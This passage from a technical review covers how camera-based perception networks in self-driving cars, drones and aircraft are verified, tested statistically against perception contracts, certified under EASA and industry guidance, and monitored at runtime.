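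Unlike the landing model, this one allows for noise. Up to a chosen number of pixels anywhere in the image may be wrong, and the error bound grows with that number. A large object in front of the sign or a change in the overall lighting would make more pixels wrong than the model allows. Santa Cruz and colleagues also used a real camera to record 1,320 frames of the runway model among other objects, and the errors in the 12 frames they show were within the certified bounds.

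### Positions that produce the same image

A camera can move without changing its digital image as long as no part of the scene moves into a different pixel. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this fact to avoid network verification. They model the scene as coloured triangles and calculate regions of camera positions that all give the same image. The network must give the same output throughout such a region, so they need to run it only once per region. They then move the whole region according to the network's command, check that it hits no obstacle on the way, divide it into new regions and repeat the process.

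The network can be any size, but the number of regions grows quickly with the detail of the scene. One pixel of the camera in the study covers about 21 centimetres at a distance of 14.5 metres. If the scene has a single corner at that distance, the camera can move sideways by up to 21 centimetres before the corner enters another pixel. With 500 such corners, some corner changes pixels every 0.4 millimetres on average.

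Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a model of a drone that follows a road. A five-layer network takes images of 49 by 49 pixels and outputs a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The drone starts somewhere in a cube with 1-centimetre sides and has to fly 9.5 metres without hitting a tree. The basic algorithm proved this for a scene with 36 triangle edges in 54 seconds but did not finish within the 30-minute limit on a scene with 66. A second version joins all regions that lead to the same command into one larger shape. If this shape hits an obstacle, the algorithm traces the collision back to check whether it is possible for the drone or only results from the enlargement. This version proved safety for a scene with 636 edges in 28 minutes and for one with 313 edges in 40 minutes. In the largest scene, with 786 edges, it succeeded only with a starting region a quarter of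 the original size.

A cubic metre of starting positions contains a million of these cubes, so the method is far from covering a realistic range of flights. The modelled camera always faces the same way, even when the drone turns, and nothing in the scene moves. The method also requires images to match exactly, so if sensor noise alters one pixel, the network receives an image it was never run on and the proof no longer applies.

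### Bounding all the views of a scene

One way to relax exact equality is to give each pixel a range of colours, so that one "interval image" stands for many similar pictures. Mitra and colleagues report that a follow-up to the drone study used interval images and could verify much larger problems.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes such ranges for scenes made of Gaussian splats. A splat is a soft, coloured, partly transparent blob, and software can use photographs of a real place to build a scene from hundreds of thousands of them. Given a range of camera positions and orientations, the program calculates a lower and an upper bound for the colour of every pixel. In one example, the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways in front of a toy bulldozer, and the bounds contain every image along the way.

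The program follows the four steps of ordinary rendering. It converts each blob to the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, works out how opaque it is at a given pixel and blends the blobs' colours from front to back. The linear bounds that verifiers use for networks also work for the first two steps. The third step requires inverting a matrix that is known only to within a range, so the program approximates the inverse near the middle of that range and bounds the remaining error.

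The last step is difficult because the order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. Suppose a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front. A bound that merges every possible order allows full red, green and blue at once, and so includes a white pixel that no camera position produces. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by considering, for each pair of blobs, whether one hides the other. Their program handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method, which works on triangles and doesn't allow the camera to rotate.

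To prove conformance, a network verifier would take these bounds as its input region. The colour ranges alone would make the region too large, because they treat pixels separately. If moving the camera shifts the edge of a white line across ten pixels, each pixel can be light or dark. The ranges then allow a chequered pattern as well as a clean edge, and the network would have to give a permitted estimate for both. A network that meets its contract on every view of the scene could therefore fail the check. Splitting the camera positions into smaller ranges reduces this problem but requires more checks.

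A splat scene contains far more detail than two white lines, but it is also an approximation, because software fits it to a limited set of photographs. Its colours also reflect the light on the day the photographs were taken. To cover other weather or light, an engineer would have to vary the scene itself. The method allows this in principle, but the engineer must still specify how rain or dusk changes the blobs.

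### Image models learned from data

A learned model learns such variation from examples. For the taxiing problem, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a second network that learns to tell them from the training images, and the two are trained against each other. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that account for differences between images taken in the same state. According to Akinwande and colleagues, this generator was too large to verify easily, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one, with 232,000 parameters, to imitate it. They divided the starting states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells and analysed the joined system with standard verification tools.

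The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore added a measure called recall. Mitra and colleagues explain that it evaluates how well the generator captures the range of plausible images. High recall means that most images in a sample have a close counterpart among the generated ones.

These proofs concern the safety of the closed loop and don't use a perception contract. The boxes that enclose the reachable states at each step also contain states that can't occur. For example, the aircraft furthest to the right may be the ones that have already turned furthest to the left, but a box around all the aircraft also contains one far to the right and still pointing right. The next step starts from this box, so the extra states accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak reduced the problem in 2025 by joining several steps of generator, network, controller and dynamics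 into one deep network and bounding it as a whole, which preserves the connection between position and heading. A contract would avoid the accumulation on the perception side, because conformance concerns one image at a time, but the contract requires a suitable invariant.

Cai, Fan and Bak also introduced a harder test, in which a car with a camera has to stop before an obstacle. The starting distance ranges from 0 to 60 metres and the speed from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues returned to this problem with a combination of methods. They first simulate thousands of runs from each cell to find collisions, then compute bounds forwards in time. For cells that remain undecided, they also work backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it. They report these results:

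| Image model | Verified by | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe even with perfect perception. Full braking slows the modelled car by 7.9 metres per second each second, so the car needs about 57 metres to stop from the highest speed. In about 32% of the starting range, the obstacle is too close for any controller to stop in time.

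In the complete result for the greyscale GAN, each of the generator's four latent numbers varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. Generators are usually trained with latent values of around 1 in size, so the proof probably covers only a small part of the variation that the generator can produce. The latents also have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof applies to.

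### World models with physical settings

To avoid this, Akinwande and colleagues designed their own world model, a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe in its environment. Its inputs are the state and the sun's height, which can range from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. They trained it on frames from the driving simulator CARLA with known states and sun heights. The colour version has fewer than 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai, Fan and Bak had built for colour images. The verification problem that this GAN creates did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU.

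The small model's images were also closer to the simulator's. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, it scored 0.82 on frames it had not trained on, and the GAN scored 0.49. The comparison probably favours the small model, because its training frames came from the same set of recordings as the test frames, while the GAN's training data is unpublished. The proof on colour images is still incomplete. Akinwande and colleagues have yet to analyse nearly all of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing the proof would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also replaced the test's original attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, and they don't claim that the bounds account for every rounding error in the GPU's arithmetic.

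The verifier lets the sun's height change freely at every step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. Real sunlight changes far more slowly, but the assumption is conservative because it includes all runs in which the light stays constant. A more serious limitation is that the sun's height only rescales and shifts the brightness of the image's layers, while the state determines the shapes. This makes verification easier, but the model can hardly represent shadows that move as the sun sinks. Such a shadow was one of the causes of failure in Fremont and colleagues' tests of TaxiNet.

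### Whether the model covers real images

All of these proofs apply to images from the model. For a proof to carry over to the real camera s, every image that the camera can record must also be one the model can produce:

for every x in R and e in E, there is a z in Z such that ŝ(x, z) = s(x, e)

Like conformance itself, this is a statement about all real images, and nobody can prove it from the network's weights. Engineers can only compare the model with sample camera images. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticised earlier abstractions for being based on samples, but their own claim that a runway looks like two white lines needs the same kind of evidence.

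The condition is also almost certainly false if taken literally. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. A camera image with a little random noise will almost never lie exactly on that surface. The verifier therefore has to allow a tolerance around each generated image that is at least as large as the model's error.

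Current models may be too inaccurate for a proof that covers the camera's images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the best taxiing world model of Akinwande and colleagues had a typical error of 0.032 per pixel, and the small GAN's was 0.041. In the stress tests by Julian and colleagues, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel made a similar network fail. A tolerance wide enough to cover the camera's images could therefore include images that cause the network to fail, and the proof would not succeed. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and a better choice of latents for each frame would reduce the models' errors.

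For safety, it would be enough for the real image and the model's image to lead to similar estimates, even if the images differ. An engineer can test this by running the network on real images with known ground truth and checking whether each estimate lies within the range that the model gives for that state. But the same images and ground truth would also show directly whether the estimates satisfy the contract.

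The proof still adds something to such a test because it covers every position and sun height between the tested ones. It therefore can't miss a narrow range of states in which the network fails, provided that the model reproduces the cause of the failure. It provides no evidence about factors missing from the model, such as rain or a dirty lens. Physical settings at least make these omissions visible. An engineer can compare "sun from 0 to 90 degrees, dry road" with the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, but can't do this with a latent number between −0.8 and 0.8.

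Habeeb and colleagues defend the use of synthetic scenes by citing the track tests of Fremont and colleagues. But those tests involved only one car and one type of scenario, and one of the 15 cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. A proof that failed that often would be a weak guarantee. The learned camera models lack even this much evidence. Their training and test images all came from simulators, so the published error figures compare artificial images with each other. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the real camera, and they propose training world models on real camera data next.

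## Testing whether a network meets its contract

Engineers can check the network's estimates on pictures from the real camera, so testing does not depend on whether an image model matches that camera. Astorga and colleagues recommend using images collected in the field, plus synthetic ones for rare and borderline cases.

Testing can show at best that violations are rare. The calculation is simple, but the conditions it requires are much harder to meet.

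### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the module violates its contract on a fraction p of all images, and the engineer draws N images independently. The probability that none of them reveals a violation is (1 − p)^N. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the engineer chooses N so large that a module this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the test needs about 3/p images without a violation.

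| Violation rate to rule out | Images needed | Time at 30 images per second | Time with one image per one-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 seconds | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 28 hours | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.2 years | 5,700 years |

The last column is the more realistic one, because successive frames are correlated and a minute of video is far from 1,800 independent samples.

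The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a module that passed is good. That probability would also depend on how good such modules usually are. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 4.6/p images instead of 3/p. Allowing a violation or two is also practical, since at 95% confidence a plan that allows one needs 4.7/p images and a plan that allows two needs 6.3/p. But the engineer has to fix the plan in advance, because extending the test after every violation until the figures look acceptable gives a bad module extra chances to pass.

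### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation requires failure rates at or below the lowest in the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. They don't consider it excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

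In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what such a figure means for a program that receives K inputs per second. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in a time t is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Flight-control software receives about 10 inputs per second. If it may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, p has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side the wait would be 114 years. (A zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes three times as long.)

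Butler and Finelli considered faster testing, which helps if the program receives few inputs in service and the tester can run through them quickly. At one input per day in service and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 months instead of the million years. They thought this was little use for real-time systems, which receive many inputs per second. They also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The same problem limits perception tests. A graphics processor can run a small network on thousands of images per second, but each image needs ground truth.

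Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. For an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. Someone who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have almost believed in the million before testing began.

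A perception module doesn't have to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour by itself, since many contract violations do no harm and another sensor may catch the rest. If only one violation in 1,000 led to an accident, a limit of one violation per million hours would be enough, but the engineer would need evidence for the one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn against multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant programs as if the failures were independent. Experiments found that programs written by separate teams failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are harder than others for any program. Low sun is probably such an input for two networks that process images of the same runway.

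In other branches of engineering, a short test under exaggerated stress can replace a long one under normal stress. For example, a beam that carries three times its intended load will probably carry the intended load for years. Littlewood and Strigini object that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Perception networks can fail in both ways. Fog and distance behave like stresses, so a network that works in thick fog will probably work in mist. But TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's own shadow on clear afternoons is much more like the software failures that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

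### Samples drawn as in operation

The bound limits the violation rate only for images drawn in the same way as the test images. Li and colleagues make this explicit by defining conformance relative to a probability distribution over states and conditions. The violation rate therefore depends on both the network and the distribution. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of ordinary programs also varies greatly from one user to another. They knew of no method for converting a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

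For example, suppose a network violates its contract on 1 in 10,000 bright images and 1 in 100 dark ones. If 2% of the test images are dark, the overall violation rate in the test is 0.03%. If the vehicle spends 20% of its time in the dark, the rate in use is 0.21%, about seven times as high.

If no condition is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, so 3k/p images without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of p in use. In the example, k is 10 because dark images are ten times as common in use as in the test. A test set with equal numbers of bright and dark images has k = 1.6, so it needs only 60% more images than a perfectly matched set, and it provides far more evidence about performance in the dark. These bounds assume that engineers know how common each condition is. If a condition is missing from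 the test, k is infinite and the test puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

Testers can just as easily overestimate how independent their images are. Three million images from ten runways cover only ten runways. If the network works on all ten, it could still fail on up to 26% of the runways in service, at 95% confidence.

### States the vehicle visits

The vehicle steers using the network's estimates, so its position depends on the network, although the lighting does not. Images recorded while a person drives come mostly from the middle of the lane, but the car may move away from the middle when it steers using the network's estimates.

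The one-dimensional example shows how far the two distributions can diverge. Suppose there is no wind and the network's error is always −0.4 metres. The vehicle then settles 0.4 metres to the left of the line, and every later image comes from that position. In a test set spread evenly from −1 to 1 metre, only 1% of the images come from within a centimetre of it. Near that position k is about 100, so a rate that looks negligible over the whole interval may be serious where the vehicle stays.

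One remedy is to keep the network in control during testing and treat each run as one sample, as Waite and colleagues did for their conformal bounds. The states then have the right distribution for that controller, provided that the starting positions and surroundings do, but this gives far fewer samples than counting each frame. The other remedy is to spread the test images over the whole region where the contract must hold and accept the factor k.

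### Reachable states and the circularity objection

For the second remedy, that region has to include every state the real system can reach, because the safety theorem of Li and colleagues requires the contract to hold in all of them. But nobody knows those states before the safety proof, and the proof uses the contract. Li and colleagues concede that this looks circular.

They reply that the first region can be a very crude overestimate, because it only has to contain the reachable states. An engineer can then use the contract to prove a much tighter bound. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that kerbs stop the vehicle from going more than 3 metres to either side of the line. If the engineer finds errors of at most 0.6 metres everywhere between the kerbs, they can prove that the vehicle stays within 1 metre of the line. They can then test more densely in that smaller region and fit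 a narrower contract there.

The argument is sound as long as the crude bound doesn't depend on the network. The kerbs meet that condition, and so does the limit on how far the aircraft can travel: taxiing at 5 metres per second for 30 seconds, it can't end up more than 150 metres from where it started. But that region includes a lot of grass, where the estimates may be so poor that no useful contract covers them. The engineer then needs a tighter outer bound, perhaps from a satellite receiver that halts the aircraft 20 metres from the centreline, or has to guess an invariant and check it one step at a time.

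A crude test region also weakens the statistics. Li and colleagues' landing aircraft has six state variables. If the region is twice as wide as necessary in each of them, only 1 in 64 evenly spread samples falls where the aircraft will fly. For their racing drone, which has 12 variables, the fraction is 1 in 4,096. The violation rate where the vehicle will fly could therefore be higher than the measured rate by a factor of 64 for the aircraft and 4,096 for the drone.

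The reply also does not fully apply to contracts that hold for only 90% of estimates. A violation can take the system outside the region computed in the proof, as happened in one of the simulated landings, and the tests inside that region are then no longer relevant.

### Ground truth and label error

On real roads and runways, the engineer has to measure the ground truth. Astorga and colleagues suggest fitting a test vehicle with special sensors that measure its position and heading, and checking the network's estimates against the contract while the vehicle drives.

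The test also has to allow for errors in those sensors. In the one-dimensional example, the contract permits estimates from 2x − 1.6 to 2x + 1.6. If the reference sensor measures x to within 0.05 metres, an estimate is certain to conform only if it lies at least 0.1 metres inside the limits calculated from the measured value. The test must allow for timing errors as well, because at 30 metres per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds between the camera and the reference sensor shifts the distance to an obstacle by 0.6 metres.

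When people label the images by hand, some labels may be wrong. Most wrong labels make a good estimate look like a violation. With one wrong label in 1,000, a test on three million images could produce about 3,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check every alarm to find the real violations. Labels that hide a real violation are more dangerous. If the annotators consistently mark the start of the runway two metres too close, a network trained on their labels learns the same error. The test labels contain that error too, so the test won't detect it, however many images it uses.

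A real violation either shows up against the label or coincides with a wrong label. Therefore

true violation rate ≤ measured violation rate + share of wrong labels

A test can't establish that a network's error rate is below the share of wrong labels in the test data unless the engineer knows that the network and the labels are rarely wrong on the same inputs. Showing that fewer than one label in a million is wrong requires independently checking three million labels.

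### Simulated images

A simulator provides exact ground truth and as many images as the engineer has time for, so three billion samples are conceivable. They establish a violation rate only for simulated images. To bound the rate on real images, let d be the share of scenes in which the network meets the contract on the simulated image but violates it on the real one. The violation rate on real images is then at most the simulated rate plus d.

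Only real images can show that d is small. If 3,000 scenes, each photographed and simulated, produce no such case, d is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Even a billion simulated images then support a claim of about 1 in 1,000 at most. As with an image model, the photographs alone would support the same claim if the network conformed on all of them.

Simulation is more useful for conditions that are rare in the field. If low sun behind wet tarmac occurs in one landing in 10,000, a direct test would need about 30 million landings to collect 3,000 examples. An engineer can instead render 3,000 such scenes and weight the result by how often the condition occurs. The resulting figure depends on the weather records and the quality of the rendering, and the zero-failure bound doesn't account for errors in either.

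### Retraining

When a test reveals a violation, the developer will want to retrain the network. Littlewood and Strigini examined the equivalent step in ordinary software, repairing a fault. Programmers first find the faults that show up most often, so each later repair improves reliability less. In one system they analysed, the total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

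Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, whereas a programmer who edits code can point to the lines that changed. It can also affect how the network handles images other than those that prompted it. For example, retraining TaxiNet with extra pictures of an intersection made it worse overall. Strictly, the count of images without a violation therefore goes back to zero after retraining.

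Each release also needs fresh test images. A network whose violation rate is exactly p passes the zero-failure test 5% of the time, so if a developer tries ten such networks on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the developer reuses a single test set, they also learn which images are difficult and may end up with a network suited to those images, even without training on them.

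Some evidence remains usable after a change. If the engineer redesigns the controller, the contract changes but the network doesn't, so the engineer can check the stored pairs of ground truth and estimate against the new contract without new images, provided the pairs cover the region the new controller will use. After a small retraining, an engineer could run the old and new networks on unlabelled images and count how often their estimates differ by more than a set margin. If the old network met its contract with that margin to spare, the new one's violation rate is at most the old bound plus the rate of such differences. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, but the test still needs 3/p of them.

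### System failure targets and the CoDANN studies

Aviation regulators start from a failure target for the whole system, which the developer has to convert into an error rate for the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied neural networks with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, in two projects named Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first, in 2020, supplied a camera-based landing guidance system that EASA later used as a worked example. The second examined the visual detection of other aircraft. The safety chapter of *CoDANN II* covers the network's assurance level, inputs unlike the training data, and combining the network with classical filtering and tracking.

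Filtering out isolated errors can let a system tolerate a higher violation rate, which is easier to test. Suppose a landing aid may fail once in 100,000 hours and its camera takes 30 images per second, or 108,000 per hour. If every contract violation counted as a failure, the network could violate its contract on only about one in 11 billion images. With a filter that ignores isolated errors, the system might fail only after five violations in a row. If violations were independent, a network that violated its contract on 1% of images would produce five in a row about once in 93,000 hours. That almost meets the target, and a few hundred test images are enough to check a rate of 1%.

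But successive frames are correlated. If each violation has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the same network produces runs of at least five violations about 70 times an hour, and the filter hardly helps.

Learning theory offers a way to derive the error rate from the training images, without a separate test. The simplest version extends the zero-failure bound to every network the training could have produced. A network with two million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^64,000,000 possible settings. A setting with a violation rate of p passes N images with a probability of at most e^(−pN). To make it improbable that any bad setting passes, N has to be at least

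(64,000,000 × ln 2 + 3) / p

Here, 44 million replaces the 3 in the zero-failure bound, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 44 billion training images instead of 3,000 test images. Sharper bounds exist, but a separate test set avoids the problem altogether, because the engineer fixes the network before drawing the test images. EASA has continued to look for usable results. MLEAP, its research project on approving machine-learning applications, had "generalisation guarantee" as one of three main topics, alongside representative data and robustness.

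### Certification documents in late 2026

Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper, from March 2024, is the most detailed regulatory text that has been finalized. It is guidance, not law, though EASA can apply it to an individual project. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the network is meant to work, choose performance metrics, and use those metrics to obtain an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to safety. A perception contract would suit this well because it defines a failure by its effect on the system.

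Asking for a probability departs from normal practice, because it holds a neural network to a numerical standard that conventional software doesn't have to meet. EASA explains that aviation safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and don't quantify software reliability. Instead, developers follow a recognised process, and the authority accepts that the process makes errors sufficiently improbable. Even the 10⁻⁹ requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults.

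In the concept paper, the developer also lists every source of uncertainty and classifies each as epistemic or aleatory. Gaps in the data count as epistemic, and more data can close them. Sensor noise and wrong labels count as aleatory, and some of that uncertainty will remain.

EASA currently accepts no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The amount of testing required supports this caution. The usual limit for the next category, major failures, is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Demonstrating that takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners fly in about a year, while demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet 10,000 years.

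The successors to this text are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and opened it for comment until 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

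In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions for regulators to ask, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, how the developer selected and labelled the data, and how the operator will notice when conditions drift away from those covered. These questions match the requirements for a meaningful test quite closely, but the list gives no sample sizes or error rates. EASA's guidance also doesn't explain how to do the first step, defining the operational design domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, proposes a method.

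The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on guidelines for aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the guidelines as under development.

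Carmakers use ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, to address hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to reduce the number that are both unknown and hazardous. They set and justify their own criteria for when the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from December 2024 that ranks below a full international standard, adds guidance for AI components, including their data sets and the safety argument.

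IEC 61508, the older general standard for safety-related electronics, contains the same tension as the research. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

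## Using contracts while the system runs

A perception contract compares the estimate with the ground truth, such as the vehicle's true distance from the centreline. A vehicle in service has only the estimate, so nobody can check during a normal drive whether a particular estimate conforms. The contract can still help the controller because, if the contract holds, each estimate narrows down where the vehicle might be.

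### Inverting the contract

A contract M assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state. Read in the other direction, it assigns a set of possible true states to each estimate. Miao and colleagues call this set the preimage:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x)

If the module conforms to M, the preimage of its estimate always contains the true state. The controller can then look for a command that is safe for every state in that preimage.

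Suppose that in the one-dimensional example, the network's estimate is at most 0.8 metres too far right and at most 0.2 metres too far left. M(x) then runs from x − 0.8 to x + 0.2, and the preimage of y runs from y − 0.2 to y + 0.8. An estimate of 0.2 therefore means the vehicle is between 0 and 1. A controller that uses the estimate as the vehicle's position moves it 0.1 metres to the right. If the vehicle is actually at 1 and the wind pushes it 0.2 metres to the left, it ends up at 1.1, outside the limit. A controller that uses 1 as the position moves the vehicle 0.5 metres to the right. From any starting point between 0 and 1, the vehicle then ends up between −0.7 and 0.7.

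The M in this example conforms to the network but isn't correct for the original controller. If it were both, the original controller would already be safe. Inversion helps when the network makes larger errors than the controller tolerates and the engineer knows how large they are.

The preimage also reveals some violations. Under M, an estimate of 1.5 implies a true position of at least 1.3, which is outside the invariant, so either the network has violated M or the vehicle has already left the interval. Most violations cannot be detected this way. For example, if the vehicle is at 1 and the estimate is −0.5, the preimage runs from −0.7 to 0.3, which looks ordinary.

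### Learned sets for landing a quadcopter

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn an inverse perception contract directly from data. They tested it on a small quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. The contract is a neural network that takes the quadcopter's state and the pad's estimated position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. They trained it on 5,000 measurements with a known pad position. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad, but also large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the pad without helping to locate it.

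The perception module was conventional code that located a printed marker on the pad. A motion-capture system in the room gave the quadcopter its position, and most of the error arose because the camera images lagged behind that system.

Let p be the number of parameters in the learned network, N the number of training samples, L a limit on how fast its output can change with its parameters, and α a margin used in training. With a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²), the share of ellipsoids that miss the true position is at most

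average training loss + (12L/α)·√(p/N) + ε

The layer sizes imply about 11,000 parameters, so √(p/N) is about 1.5 and the middle term is about 18L/α. If L is more than about α/18, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Sun and colleagues give no value for L or α.

The practical evidence comes from a flight test in which 0.19% of the ellipsoids missed the pad. The paper reports about 300 measurements for this test, but one miss in 300 would already be 0.33%, so the true number of measurements was probably higher. Increasing the camera's image buffer, and with it the delay, raised the miss rate from 0.19% to 4.07% at a buffer size of four and 11.05% at five. The learned set is therefore valid only for the delay it was trained on, and the quadcopter cannot detect when the delay has changed.

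To land safely, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high around the pad's position. If the ellipsoid fitted into a box of that size, the quadcopter flew to the top of the ellipsoid, above its centre, and switched off its motors. Otherwise, it flew towards the centre, stopped at the ellipsoid's surface to avoid hitting the pad, and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, each with the pad in a different place. A version that always relied on its first measurement failed in nine of ten trials.

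The comparison shows that the first measurement was not good enough, but a simple rule to measure again from closer up might have worked as well. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The 0.19% miss rate is an average over all measurements, while the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If one measurement in 20 had a small ellipsoid and all the misses were among these, the miss rate at landing would be 3.8%.

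This caution slows the quadcopter down, and the delay has no upper limit. Sun and colleagues point out that a new measurement isn't necessarily more accurate than the last, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring until its battery ran out.

### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues correct the estimate while the car keeps driving, since a car in traffic can't hold its position and measure again. Their simulated car follows another vehicle along a lane, using one network to detect that vehicle and another to detect the lane.

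Before the drive, a Bayesian neural network is trained to predict the true state from the estimate, using 5,000 pairs of the two collected in 20 kinds of weather. Its weights are drawn at random for each query, so its answers vary slightly. During the drive, the program queries the network repeatedly with the current estimate and treats the answers as the preimage, the set of true states that could have produced that estimate. It then picks the state with the highest risk, a score that grows as the car gets closer to the lane edge or the vehicle ahead, or points further away from the lane's direction. The original controller acts as if this were the true state.

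Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is safe if the preimage always contains the true state and the risk score meets a strong condition: any command that keeps the car safe in one state must also keep it safe in every less risky state. This condition is plausible for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It doesn't generally hold for steering, because moving away from one edge of the lane brings the car closer to the other. Suppose the network in the one-dimensional example can be wrong by 0.8 metres in either direction. An estimate of 0.2 then puts the vehicle between −0.6 and 1. The riskiest position is 1, so the controller moves the vehicle 0.5 metres to the right. If the vehicle was actually at −0.6 and the wind also pushes it to the right, it ends up at −1.3, which is unsafe. Only a move of exactly 0.2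 metres is safe for all the possible positions. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk score by trial and error to satisfy the condition.

They tested 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and failed in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and did no harm in the other nine. Its success depended heavily on the steering controller:

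| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to preimages that did not contain the true state. On test data from scenarios outside the training set, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They expect any method that learns the preimage from data to have the same problem.

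With the correction, the car took only 2.8% longer to finish on average than with perfect perception. But completion time doesn't reflect every form of overcaution. In one clear-weather run, when the road curved slightly more, the preimage widened and the car steered much harder than it needed to.

### Monitoring on instrumented sites

On an instrumented test track, a program can check each estimate against the contract while the vehicle drives. Astorga and colleagues report that one check takes about 0.003 seconds, fast enough for a camera's frame rate.

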